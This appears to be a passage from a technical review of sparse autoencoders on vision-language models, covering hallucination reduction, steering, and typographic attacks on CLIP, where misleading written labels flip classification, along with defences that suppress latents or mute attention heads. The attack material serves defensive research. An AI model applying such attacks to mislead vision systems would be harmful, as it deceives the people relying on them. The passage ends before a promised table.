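The left-hand penalty discourages a latent from spreading over several regions. Without the factor 1/N, the penalty is 2² = 4 for a latent active on four patches of a bench, and (√2 + √2)² = 8 for a latent active on two patches of the bench and two of the grass. The right-hand penalty encourages patches in the same region to share latents. Without the factor 1/G, it is 2 for one latent active on all four bench patches, and 4 for four latents each active on a different one.

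The new SAE used 180 to 215 latents per token, compared with 256 for a TopK SAE, and still explained over 99% of the variance. In layer 15, the average overlap between a latent's active patches and its best-fitting region rose from 0.52 to 0.59. But these regions come from the same procedure that the penalties use, so the improvement mostly shows that training worked as intended.

The penalties apply only to image tokens, yet Liao and colleagues report that latents also became more consistent between images and text. They had models describe each latent's images and texts separately and compare the two descriptions. The "matching, of all" column below multiplies the two columns to its left:

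| Layer | SAE | Described in both | Matching, of these | Matching, of all | Images only | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | TopK | 77% | 29% | 23% | 18% | 5% |
| 5 | Structured | 72% | 34% | 24% | 26% | 2% |
| 10 | TopK | 77% | 33% | 25% | 19% | 5% |
| 10 | Structured | 48% | 37% | 18% | 50% | 2% |
| 15 | TopK | 68% | 32% | 22% | 27% | 5% |
| 15 | Structured | 40% | 35% | 14% | 58% | 2% |
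| 20 | TopK | 66% | 31% | 20% | 27% | 7% |
| 20 | Structured | 55% | 32% | 18% | 42% | 3% |

With the structured SAE, the share of latents described in both modalities whose descriptions match rises at every layer. But fewer latents are described in both, so the share of all latents with matching descriptions falls at three of the four layers. The method seems to make many poorly matched bimodal latents respond only to images, and it also loses some well-matched ones.

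A latent can be active on both images and text without representing a shared concept. Even in the ordinary SAE, the image and text descriptions don't match for about 70% of the latents that have both. One latent in the structured SAE responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text.

The TopK rows also show no rise in matching latents with depth, whereas the human ratings of LLaVA-NeXT do. The models, SAEs and judges all differ, so it's unclear which explains the disagreement. In both SAEs, far more latents respond only to images than only to text, as expected when image tokens dominate the training data.

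### Separate banks for images, text and both

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MA-SAE, which divides its latents in advance into vision, text and shared banks. Image tokens can use the vision and shared banks, while text tokens can use the text and shared banks. Each token activates a fixed number of latents from each of its two banks. The reconstruction error is averaged separately for images and text so that the modality with more tokens doesn't dominate.

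A text token could still activate latents in the shared bank that never fire on images. To prevent this, Liang and colleagues average each shared latent's activations over the image tokens and over the text tokens of each example. They rescale these averages across the batch and compute $C_{ij}$, the correlation between latent i on images and latent j on text. The extra loss is

$$\frac1p\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\frac{\lambda}{p^2-p}\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2$$

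where p is the number of shared latents. The left-hand term rewards a latent for being active on the same examples in both modalities. The right-hand term, which has a small weight, discourages different latents from duplicating each other. A latent that is equally active on every example has no correlation with anything, so it gains nothing. This avoids a problem of losses based on cosine similarity, which such latents can satisfy.

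The purpose is to reduce hallucinations, in which an assistant describes things that are not in the picture. A common method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Another language model often labels which answer is better, and its labels can depend on style. To show this, the group took 96 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B and added phrases such as "appears to be" and "Based on the visual information in the image". The claims stayed the same, but the average scores from three judge models rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points from starting values between 2.1 and 2.4. After DPO on pairs labeled by such judges, LLaVA used 2.3 times as many hedging phrases as before.

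MA-SAE replaces the judge with a grounding score. Let $S_V$ be the set of shared latents that are active on at least one image token and $S_T$ the set active on at least one token of the answer. The score is

$$\frac{|S_V\cap S_T|}{|S_T|}$$

If an answer activates ten shared latents and eight of them are also active on the image, it scores 0.8. If it also mentions a dog that isn't in the image, and this activates one more shared latent, the score falls to 8/11, or 0.73. The answer with the higher score becomes the preferred one. SAE-V had earlier used ordinary latents to choose which pairs to keep, but not to decide which answer was better.

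Liang and colleagues trained an MA-SAE on the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3-8B. Its shared latents did better on five measures of feature quality than those of an ordinary SAE, the group-sparse SAE of Kaushik and colleagues, and VL-SAE, which aligns image and text vectors before encoding them. On three benchmarks, all three assistants hallucinated less after DPO with labels from the grounding score than with labels from a judge model or the other labelling methods. All methods used the same candidate answers and training settings, so the difference must come from the labels.

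This is useful evidence that the shared latents carry information about what is in a picture, and it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of them. But the score only measures which latents are active, not which ones belong together. "A red car next to a blue bus" and "a blue car next to a red bus" could activate the same shared latents and receive the same score. An answer can also get a perfect score by correctly naming just one object, if the image activates every latent that the answer does.

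## Written words, depicted objects and typographic attacks

Text can also reach a vision model as pixels, as in a photo of a shop sign or a sticky note. The written word "dog" and a photograph of a dog go through the same image encoder, and CLIP often confuses the two. This makes CLIP easy to mislead, but it also lets researchers test whether a latent that responds to both a word and an object represents a shared concept.

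### How CLIP learns to read

CLIP learns to match images with captions, and captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture. If a photograph of a shop front has the caption "our favourite bakery", reading the word "bakery" on the sign helps to match the two. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) suggests that CLIP confuses words with objects because signs and labels so often appear next to the things they name.

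In a test of CLIP's reading, 20,000 English words were rendered as images, and CLIP matched 76% of them with the right string among all 20,000. With strings of random letters it still matched 62%, so it can recognise spellings it has probably never seen.

One experiment tested whether the image encoder connects a written word with its meaning by using pictures of the written class names instead of the text encoder. A photograph of a playground counted as correctly classified if the most similar of these pictures showed the word "playground". Accuracy was 15.6% on photographs from 365 kinds of scene (chance is 0.3%) and 10.6% on ImageNet photographs (chance is 0.1%). The image encoder therefore places words near the things they name, but much less precisely than the text encoder, which reached 37% and 57%.

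### How a label changes the classification

When CLIP classifies an image, it multiplies the image's similarities with the class names by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, so small changes in similarity can change the probabilities a lot. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.26 with "dog" and 0.22 with "mouse". With only these two classes, the probability of "dog" is 98%. If adding a tag that reads "mouse" changes the similarities to 0.24 and 0.27, the probability of "mouse" rises to 95%.

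In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) wrote wrong class names on the images of ten standard datasets, and CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.6% to 34.6%.

Most studies of defences use three sets of images with real or realistic labels:

- Materzyńska and colleagues photographed 20 objects with 8 different misleading labels, for a total of 180 images.
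- The PAINT set has 110 images. It comes from an earlier defence of the same name, which fine-tunes CLIP on attacked images and then mixes the new weights with the old ones.
- RTA-100 has 1,000 images of 100 kinds of object. Azuma and Matsui made it because the other two sets were so small.

The possible answers include the misleading words, which makes the attack most likely to succeed. The size of the test sets also limits the precision of the results. At an accuracy of about 65%, the margin of error is 9 percentage points on PAINT and 3 on RTA-100.

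### Latents for writing, for a word, and for a word and its object

A latent that responds to the word "iPad" on a label could represent at least three things. They are easy to tell apart with the right images:

| The latent represents | iPad, no writing | Apple labelled "iPad" | Apple labelled "pizza" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The presence of writing | Off | On | On |
| The word "iPad" | Off | On | Off |
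| iPads, written or depicted | On | On | Off |

Latents that respond to the presence of writing are well documented. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 30,000 latents on the CLS token after CLIP's last layer and found one latent for image captions and another for watermarks.

Other latents respond to particular letters or words. One of Dreyer and colleagues' latents responds to the letter O and the digit 0. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes one that responds to both "Tamron" and "Tabor", which look alike but are unrelated in meaning. Liu, Ye and colleagues, who wrote that paper, also added 100 different words to 2,500 images. For 69% of the latents that responded to text in one layer of a ViT-B/16 encoder, at least half of the latent's ten top images had the same word. Chance can't explain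 this, because each word was on only about 25 images.

There is less evidence for latents that respond to both a word and its object. The best-known example, the Spider-Man neuron reported in 2021, is a neuron rather than an SAE latent. Thasarathan and colleagues found some SAE latents in SigLIP that responded both to objects and to related text. These are individual examples, so it's unclear how common such latents are.

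Dreyer and colleagues came closest to a systematic search. They estimated how much each latent contributes to the similarity y between an image and a class name:

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the latent's activation, and $R_j$ is approximately how much the similarity would fall if the latent were set to zero. For each ImageNet class, they looked for images of other things that CLIP matched strongly with the class name. They flagged a latent if its contribution to the similarity for such an image was more than three standard deviations above its average on real examples of the class. They checked the flagged latents by hand and ended up with 232 failure cases, 21 of which involved writing in the image.

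These cases show that a single latent can contribute a lot to a typographic error. But they are not good evidence for latents that respond equally to a word and the object it names, because the method favours latents that respond more strongly to the writing than to the object. A latent that contributed equally to photographs of iPads and to the word "iPad" would not be flagged, since its contribution to the word would be normal for the class.

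A latent that responds equally to an object and its written name is in one sense a shared concept, but it also makes the model vulnerable to typographic attacks. If its activation is the same for an iPad and for a note that reads "iPad", nothing that depends on this latent alone can distinguish them. Suppressing it would weaken the attack but also make real iPads harder to recognise. Suppressing a latent for the written word would not have this side effect. Measuring how much object recognition suffers when responses to text are suppressed therefore gives some evidence of which kind of latent matters most.

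### The linear projections of 2022

Materzyńska and colleagues tried to separate reading from object recognition before anyone had trained SAEs on CLIP. They multiplied the final embeddings by a learned matrix W with fewer rows than the embedding's 512 dimensions. A penalty on $\|I-WW^\top\|$ kept the rows nearly perpendicular to each other and close to length 1, so that W selected a subspace without stretching it.

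They trained one matrix to "forget to spell" and another to "learn to spell". The first was rewarded for matching images with their class names, even when the images had random words written on them, and penalised for matching words written in images with the same words as text. The second had roughly the opposite objective.

| Embedding | Dimensions | ImageNet photographs | Written words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
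| Original CLIP | 512 | 56.7% | 76.3% |
| Forget to spell | 256 | 50.4% | 1.4% |
| Learn to spell | 64 | 0.2% | 91.9% |

The 64-dimensional projection recognises written words better than the full embedding but is almost useless for recognising objects. The other projection barely recognises written words but keeps most of CLIP's object recognition, and it raised accuracy on the 180 attack photographs from 49.4% to 77.2%.

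CLIP's final embedding therefore contains spelling information that a linear map can isolate. However, removing this information lowered ImageNet accuracy by 6 percentage points, and when Azuma and Matsui tested Materzyńska and colleagues' published projection on ten datasets, average accuracy fell by 12 points. The projection discards half of the dimensions, so some of this loss may be unrelated to removing spelling information.

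### Suppressing the latents that respond to text

An SAE makes it possible to remove much less. Joseph and colleagues used the SAE for the last layer of their ViT-B/32 encoder. Their defence has three steps:

1. Write a misleading word on every image in ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Select each latent whose average activation is higher on the altered images than on the originals by more than a threshold τ.
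2. Add every latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity above λ with that of a selected latent.
3. Set all these latents to zero whenever CLIP processes an image.

They tried several thresholds on validation images and chose τ = 1 and λ = 0.2, which gave 495 latents, or 1% of the dictionary.

Comparing the same images with and without text is a good control, because a latent for grass or fur should not change on average. But the averaging favours latents that respond to writing in general over latents for specific words. If the added words are the 100 class names, each one appears on about 1% of the images. A latent that fires for only one word would need an average activation of 100 on the images with that word to pass the threshold, while a latent that fires for all of them would need an average of 1.

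The second step can bring back latents for particular words. A similarity of 0.2 is low (an angle of 78 degrees), but it is unlikely to arise by chance, since the similarity of two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.036. The step could also add latents for objects if their directions resemble those of the words. Measuring accuracy after each step would show which latents affect it most.

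Joseph and colleagues compared their method with Defense-Prefix, which changes the text side of CLIP. Azuma and Matsui had trained a single word vector to go before every class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". One part of the training loss rewards correct classification of attacked images. The other keeps the predictions for ordinary images close to CLIP's original ones. The two encoders stay unchanged, so both defences can run at once:

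| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| SAE | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The SAE did about as well as Defense-Prefix and lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images by only 0.7 percentage points. Its lead on PAINT was one percentage point, or about one image out of 110, although Joseph and colleagues say that it outperforms the state of the art there. Combining the defences clearly helped only on the Materzyńska set.

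Scores from different papers are not comparable here. Azuma and Matsui also used a ViT-B/32 encoder, but they measured 47% on RTA-100 without a defence and 58% with Defense-Prefix. Joseph and colleagues measured 66% without a defence.

### The attention heads that read

The remaining two defences act on attention heads instead of suppressing latents. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and each learns its own pattern of which tokens to read and what to copy from them.

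In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested where in the encoder the CLS token acquires information about written words. They put wrong class names on ImageNet-100 images and trained two linear classifiers on the CLS token at each layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. Object accuracy rose gradually through the encoder, while word accuracy stayed low in the first half and then rose sharply, to over 99% at the last layer.

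They then looked for the heads responsible. For each head, they measured what share of the CLS token's attention to patches went to patches with writing:

$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}(x)}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}$$

where $A_t(x)$ is the attention to patch t in image x. A few heads had far higher scores than the others, and all of these were in the second half of the encoder.

Dyslexify goes through the attention heads in descending order of score. It removes a head's contribution to the CLS token if this improves accuracy on images with misleading words, and skips the head otherwise. It stops when accuracy on clean images has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten skipped heads in a row. The method requires images with class labels but no training. In ViT-B/16, it removed 8 of 144 heads.

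Hufe and colleagues also varied how strongly these heads attended to patches instead of to the CLS token itself. The attacks became more effective when attention to patches increased and less effective when it decreased. The heads therefore help cause the attacks' effect, rather than only responding to the writing.

### Finding the heads with a transcoder

Liu and colleagues developed a way to find such heads without class labels. It uses a transcoder, which has the same structure as an SAE but learns to predict the output of a later step instead of reconstructing its own input. Theirs takes the outputs $x_1,\dots,x_h$ of a layer's h heads and predicts o, the vector that the attention layer adds to the residual stream:

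$$z=\sigma\big([W_1x_1,\dots,W_hx_h]+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat o=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The loss is $\|o-\hat o\|_2^2$, and only the 128 largest latents stay active. Each head has its own encoder matrix, so each latent belongs to exactly one head. In an ordinary dictionary of the same size, latents mixed the heads heavily, and the head that contributed most to a latent supplied on average only 10% to 14% of its energy.

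Liu and colleagues score the heads in two ways. The clarity score is the average CLIP similarity among the images that most activate a latent, averaged over the head's latents. Latents for writing get low scores because a book cover, a shop sign and a watermarked landscape have little in common except text. A head is selected if its clarity is more than one standard deviation below the average of its layer. The text attribution score measures how much of a latent's activation comes from patches with writing. Unlike the clarity score, it is not fully label-free, because it requires images with added text and they used a small sample of labelled images to set its threshold.

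In the selected heads, they redirect all of the CLS token's attention from the patches to the CLS token itself. An adaptive version does this only if a head's output is unusually large for an image without text. These are the average accuracies over five encoders, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The rightmost column is for ImageNet-100 images to which an image generator added neon signs, speech balloons and other text:

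| Defence | Clean images | RTA-100 | Materzyńska set | PAINT | Generated text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Transcoder, clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Transcoder, text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
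| Transcoder, clarity, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |

The transcoder methods do best on average, but not for every encoder. On ViT-L/14, Dyslexify beat both non-adaptive versions on three of the four attack sets, scoring 79.6% on PAINT against their 67.3% and 65.5%. Hufe and colleagues, who used more data, reported an average of 72.2% for Dyslexify on PAINT, slightly above the best transcoder figure.

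Liu and colleagues left out the SAE defence because its code was not available, but results against Defense-Prefix allow a rough comparison. The SAE defence roughly matched Defense-Prefix on ViT-B/32, while the text attribution version beat it by about 3 percentage points on each of the three photograph sets with ViT-B/16. The SAE defence is therefore probably a little weaker, but confirming this would require testing both on the same encoder.

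The choice of heads matters. Muting the heads chosen by clarity raised accuracy on the generated text by 13 to 23 points, depending on the encoder. Muting random sets of the same size from the same layers changed accuracy on similar images by between −5 and +8 points on average, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 4 to 12 points.

It's less clear that finding these heads requires a dictionary. Liu and colleagues muted each head separately and checked how well different scores predicted the effect. On ViT-B/16, the rank correlation was 0.57 for text attribution computed with the transcoder, but 0.65 for a similar score computed directly from the heads. Clarity, which does need latents that belong to single heads, did best at 0.71. With an ordinary dictionary, its correlation fell to 0.49.

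The selected heads seem to respond to the shapes of writing more than to words. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letters, the ranking of heads on ViT-B/16 hardly changed (a correlation of 0.98). On this encoder, plain borders without text also gave a fairly similar result, so some of the heads may attend to the edges of the image.

### What the defences lose on reading

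Classifying clean ImageNet images rarely requires reading, so a small loss of accuracy on them is weak evidence of how a model performs when the text matters. Hufe and colleagues tested Dyslexify on IIIT5K, a dataset of cropped photographs of words, where CLIP had to pick the right word from a short list. Dyslexify cut ViT-B's accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-L's from 65.8% to 35.5%, while the larger encoders lost 12 to 20 percentage points. Hufe and colleagues recommend the modified models only where the risk of an attack outweighs the value of reading.

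Liu and colleagues expect their method to impair reading too, but leave measuring the loss to future work. Joseph and colleagues report the performance lost to the SAE defence only for ImageNet. Removing 495 latents chosen for their response to text should make reading worse, though we don't know by how much. Defense-Prefix has an advantage here because it leaves the image embedding unchanged, and users can omit the prefix when the task is to read.

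Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, which runs a text detector on each image and blurs whatever it finds. On ImageNet-100 images with added words, this beat Dyslexify for all five encoders, with accuracies of 69% to 81% against 67% to 79%. It changed accuracy on clean images by at most 0.3 points. However, the detector has to run on every image, and text overlaid in standard fonts may be easier to detect than handwriting on a crumpled note.

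None of this transfers easily to assistants, which mostly receive patch tokens. The token for a patch that shows part of a letter contains that part's shape before any attention head acts, so the language model may still be able to read the letter. Liu and colleagues tested their method on several assistants by setting the outputs of selected heads in the image encoder to zero for all tokens. On the easiest questions about images with misleading text, Gemma-3 12B improved from 49.9% to 52.3%, Qwen3-VL 8B from 74.1% to 75.8%, and InternVL3.5 8B only from 63.6% to 63.7%. For Gemma, removing random heads helped about as much on all but the hardest questions.

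### Are words and objects separable in CLIP?

The SAE and Dyslexify both considerably improve accuracy under typographic attack and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean ImageNet images. Most of the attack therefore seems to depend on parts of the encoder that object recognition hardly needs. If it worked mainly through latents or heads that respond similarly to a word and the object it names, suppressing them should make objects much harder to recognise.

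But the separation is incomplete. In Hufe and colleagues' experiments, adding words to images lowered ViT-H's accuracy from 83.7% to 54.1%. Dyslexify raised it to 75.3%, and blurring the text raised it to 80.0%. Across the five encoders, Dyslexify recovered 60% to 73% of the lost accuracy and blurring recovered 79% to 90%. Some information about the text must still reach the CLS token after Dyslexify removes the selected heads. Other heads may each carry a little of it, or may handle both text and objects, so that removing them would lower accuracy on clean images too much.

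CLIP can process words and objects separately and still confuse them, because its training objective gives both the same target. A photograph of a bakery and a photograph of a sign reading "bakery" can have the same caption, so training pulls both towards that caption's embedding. The similarity with a class name is a dot product, which adds the contributions from the object and the writing without distinguishing them. We would therefore expect to find a latent near the output that fires for both, even if different heads supply the two signals. Such a latent shows that CLIP has learned to give a word and its object similar effects, but not that it represents them as one concept throughout the encoder. The 64-dimensional projection of 2022 shows that the final embedding still contains the spelling in a form that a linear map can separate, although CLIP's ordinary classification does not use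 the distinction.

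## Changing features to test what they do

Most labels for latents come from the images that activate them most strongly. Those images show when a latent fires, but not whether the rest of the model uses it. CLIP could have a latent that fires only on snow but doesn't affect how the model classifies huskies.

If the model's last step is linear, the effect of a latent is easy to write down. Let the score of class c be $w_c\cdot h$, where h is the activation vector. Changing latent j from $z_j$ to $z_j'$ moves h along the decoder direction $d_j$, so the score changes by

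$$(z_j'-z_j)\,(w_c\cdot d_j)$$

If $w_c$ and $d_j$ are perpendicular, the latent has no effect on the class, however well its top images match its label. When there are several layers between the latent and the output, researchers have to edit the latent, run the rest of the model and compare the outputs. They can clamp the latent to a fixed value, add to its activation, or remove it by setting it to zero.

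### Keeping the SAE's errors out of the result

When the SAE's edited output replaces the original vector, both the edit and the SAE's reconstruction error can change the model's behaviour. Suppose an image token is 3u + 4v, where u is the direction for "dog" and v is the direction for "sofa", and the SAE only has a latent for u. Setting the dog latent to zero leaves nothing, so the model loses the token's information about the sofa too.

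Reconstruction error alone can lower a model's accuracy. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP's CLS token with SAE reconstructions and changed nothing else. With ViT-B/32, accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 56.6% to between 30.6% and 39.5%, depending on the variant. On bird species it fell from 51.8% to between 47.5% and 49.4%.

Stevens and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the error $h-\hat h$ before the edit and adding it back afterwards. With $\hat h'$ as the edited reconstruction, the model receives

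$$h' = \hat h' + (h-\hat h) = h + (z_j'-z_j)\,d_j$$

All the unedited latents cancel out. In the example, removing the dog now leaves 4v, the sofa term. One can also compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one, but then both runs use an input that contains reconstruction error.

Adding back the error can leave part of a feature in place after its latent is removed. If an L1 penalty has shrunk the latent's activation from 2 to 1.8, the missing 0.2 is part of the error and gets added back too. So if removing a latent has no effect, the model might still be using what is left of the feature.

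### Turning an edit into a picture

A latent's top images can also fail to show which of several properties it represents. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) describe two latents that are active on nearly the same images and regions. They raised and lowered each latent in the patch tokens, keeping the rest of each token unchanged, and used a separate decoder to turn the edited tokens into images. One latent controlled whether a pattern was present, and the other controlled how dense it was.

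To test whether the edited images help, they gave GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence about a latent and asked which of two similar photographs activated it more. They tested four datasets and two encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Top images alone gave an average accuracy of 66.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Adding the edited images raised this to 67.5%, but adding ordinary photographs with low activations instead raised it to 71.7%. All three together gave 72.7%.

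The edited images add some information, but a much simpler method adds more. The test also measures how well someone can predict when a latent fires, not what the encoder does with it.

### Bird markings and segmentation maps

Stevens and colleagues tested the effects on a classifier. They trained a linear classifier for 200 bird species on CLIP's final CLS token, which reached 79.9% accuracy. Then they suppressed single latents in the patch tokens of layer 11 and looked at how the prediction changed:

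| Bird in the photograph | Latent suppressed | New prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case the newly predicted species resembles the original one but lacks the suppressed marking. This is better evidence than top images alone, because suppressing a latent that fired on blue jays but didn't affect the classifier would not have changed the prediction.

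They made similar edits to DINOv2, with a linear layer that assigns one of 151 classes to each patch. Suppressing a sand latent on all patches changed the sand's labels to "earth, ground" and "water" and left most labels in the scene unchanged. Suppressing a latent for cars removed all the cars from the layer's predictions, but also a van. After they suppressed a latent for beds, the layer labelled the bedspread as a table.

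These are selected examples, without a count of how often such edits fail. Stevens and colleagues used the linear classifiers only to read out the result and did not test them as another way to make the edit. A baseline could subtract the classifier's direction for "sand" from every patch, or change the neurons that respond most to sand. The edits show that these latents affect the output, but without such a baseline they don't show that an SAE is the best way to find directions that do.

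### Steering LLaVA with one latent

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues changed what LLaVA-1.5-7B says by editing only its image encoder, keeping the language model and the user's question the same. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on patch tokens from layer 22 of CLIP, with 64 times as many latents as neurons, and inserted it between CLIP and the rest of LLaVA. To steer the model, they clamped one latent to a value α on every patch token, decoded all the tokens and passed them on.

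Given a white image and asked for a short love poem, LLaVA first wrote one that mentioned the colour white. As Pach and colleagues increased the activation of a latent for pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. Increasing latents for polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows also changed the titles LLaVA invented for scientific articles.

Negative values had the opposite effect. Given a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, LLaVA at first called the knives wooden utensils and then left them out, while still describing the board and the strawberries. In another photograph, a laptop became a computer monitor and then disappeared from the description. However, the latents are normally zero when their concept is absent, so a negative value both removes the concept and pushes the token in the opposite direction.

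For a larger test, they asked LLaVA for a one-word description and clamped latents to 100, one at a time. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the word was to the latent's 16 top images:

| Input | Latents tested | Similarity, unsteered | Similarity, steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A white image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet images | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

For reference, the paper gives scores of 0.185 for random pairs of images and class names and 0.283 for correct pairs. It mistakenly describes the result as an improvement of about 22% "when considering the range" between these bounds, which understates the effect of steering. The gain on the white image, 0.047, is 22% of the unsteered score and 48% of the range. For ImageNet images, the gain is 25% of the unsteered score and 53% of the range.

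Pach and colleagues don't add the reconstruction error back. On the white image, this error is the same whichever latent they clamp, so it can't explain why a pencil latent produces pencils and a rainbow latent produces rainbows. But leaving it out could raise the average similarity a little if that made LLaVA name some common object instead of answering "white". Comparing each steered word with the top images of a different latent would show how much of the gain is specific to the latent.

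### Mean differences as a baseline

A simpler way to get a steering direction is to take the average activation over images that show a concept and subtract the average over images that don't. This requires labelled examples but no SAE.

Kravets and colleagues say that Pach and colleagues showed SAE directions work better than mean differences for both inserting and removing concepts. The preprint by Pach and colleagues does not compare SAE directions with mean differences or raw neurons, so Kravets and colleagues may be referring to the later conference paper.

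Chatzoudis and colleagues came close to testing mean differences in CLIP. For each image, they retrieved similar images and used the true labels to separate those in the most relevant class from the rest. They steered along the difference between the two groups' average SAE latents and compared this with steering by CLIP's own embeddings. With ViT-B/32, steering with SAE latents did better on bird species (58.8% against 56.4%), about equally well on CIFAR-100 (82.0% against 81.9%) and worse on Tiny-ImageNet (73.3% against 80.4%).

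They also have a version that needs no labels and amplifies all of an image's active latents together. It improved accuracy by 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points on these three datasets with two encoders. But their algebra shows that, apart from the SAE's error, this just moves the embedding further from the average image. That can be done without an SAE, and the main results do not include this baseline.

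The evidence from language models is also mixed. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that SAE steering beat steering with mean activation differences on mathematical reasoning but only matched it on following instructions. Steering along an SAE direction at constant strength often made the model repeat a single word, so Xie reduced the strength from token to token.

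### Removing and replacing one object

Kravets and colleagues tested whether steering can change one object without disturbing the rest of the scene. For 100 COCO photographs, they tried to make an assistant either stop mentioning an object or describe a different one in its place. A language model judged the new descriptions. In the table below, an edit is "clean" if it succeeded without adding details that are not in the photograph.

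Their own method uses directions from a text SAE, after training the projector so that this SAE can reconstruct image tokens. They compared it with the method of Pach and colleagues and with PatchSAE, which they adapted for steering:

| Method | Encoder | Removal, clean | Removal, invented details | Replacement, clean | Replacement, invented details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pach and colleagues, all patches | CLIP | 11% | 84% | 8% | 49% |
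| Pach and colleagues, object's patches | CLIP | 24% | 23% | 23% | 14% |
| PatchSAE, object's patches | CLIP | 5% | 55% | 34% | 31% |
| Text SAE, constrained projector | CLIP | 18% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| Text SAE, constrained projector | DINOv2 | 47% | 49% | 59% | 28% |
| Text SAE, ordinary projector | DINOv2 | 10% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

Clamping a latent on all patches removed the object in 95% of cases but nearly always changed something else too, so the careful removal of knives and laptops in the earlier examples is not typical. Even the best method added made-up details in about half the removals. For example, when it removed a cat from a couch, the assistant described a person sitting there instead.

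Kravets and colleagues report that their method improves on the best earlier one by 35% for removal and 47% for replacement. A clean edit scored two points and an edit with invented details scored one. The methods compared differ in their vision model (DINOv2 or CLIP) as well as in how they steer it. With CLIP, Kravets and colleagues' method did worse than Pach and colleagues' on both tasks. An SAE trained on DINOv2's patches would make a fairer comparison. Kravets and colleagues did not test raw neurons or mean differences.

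The ordinary projector is a useful control because it was tested with the same encoder and the same kind of edit. Text directions rarely worked unless training had moved the image tokens closer to the text SAE's dictionary.

### How many latents can steer CLIP?

Joseph and colleagues developed a steerability score to measure how precisely each latent changes CLIP's output. They embed 5,000 words and turn an image's similarities with them into probabilities. They then clamp a latent on all patches and compare the new probabilities $\tilde p$ with the old ones p. With V as the vocabulary, the score of latent f is

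$$S_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{v\in V}\big(\tilde p_i(v)-p_i(v)\big)^2$$

where i runs over N images. If the original probabilities are small, a latent that moves all the probability to one word scores 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores 0.1. A latent counts as steerable if it scores above 0.1.

When clamped to 150, 1,322 of 12,000 latents from layer 11 (11%) were steerable. About 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". Joseph and colleagues report that 10% to 15% of latents in the deeper layers are typically steerable, and that the share is similar for neurons. The SAE's advantage is that it has far more units than there are neurons.

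Joseph and colleagues also compared how many of the 5,000 words each kind of unit could reach. In a sample of a quarter of the units in layer 11, roughly 12,000 latents reached about 550 words, and 192 neurons reached about 50. That is one word per 22 latents, compared with one per four neurons. We would expect some diminishing returns, since many latents may promote the same word. A fairer baseline, which they did not run, would use 12,000 random directions or combinations of neurons.

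A high score doesn't mean the latent is monosemantic, as Joseph and colleagues acknowledge. A latent that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5. The score also rises when the original word loses probability. If an image starts with a 60% probability of "dog" and clamping spreads that probability over thousands of unrelated words, the score is about 0.36, although the latent hasn't steered CLIP towards anything. Clamping to 150 also tests the latent at a high strength, and its effect at its usual strength may differ.

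### Suppressing hair colour and backgrounds

Setting latents to zero is closer to how the model normally runs. Besides their typographic defence, Joseph and colleagues used this method to reduce CLIP's reliance on misleading cues. The tasks were to classify celebrities as male or female without relying on blond hair, and to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds when the background is misleading. For each task, they selected latents that were more active when the cue was present and set them to zero, one layer at a time. They did the same with neurons and also zeroed random latents.

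The table shows the accuracy for whichever group the model classified worst, in the best layer. The strict setting chooses latents that improve both this and overall accuracy, while the relaxed one tolerates a loss of up to 4% in the other groups:

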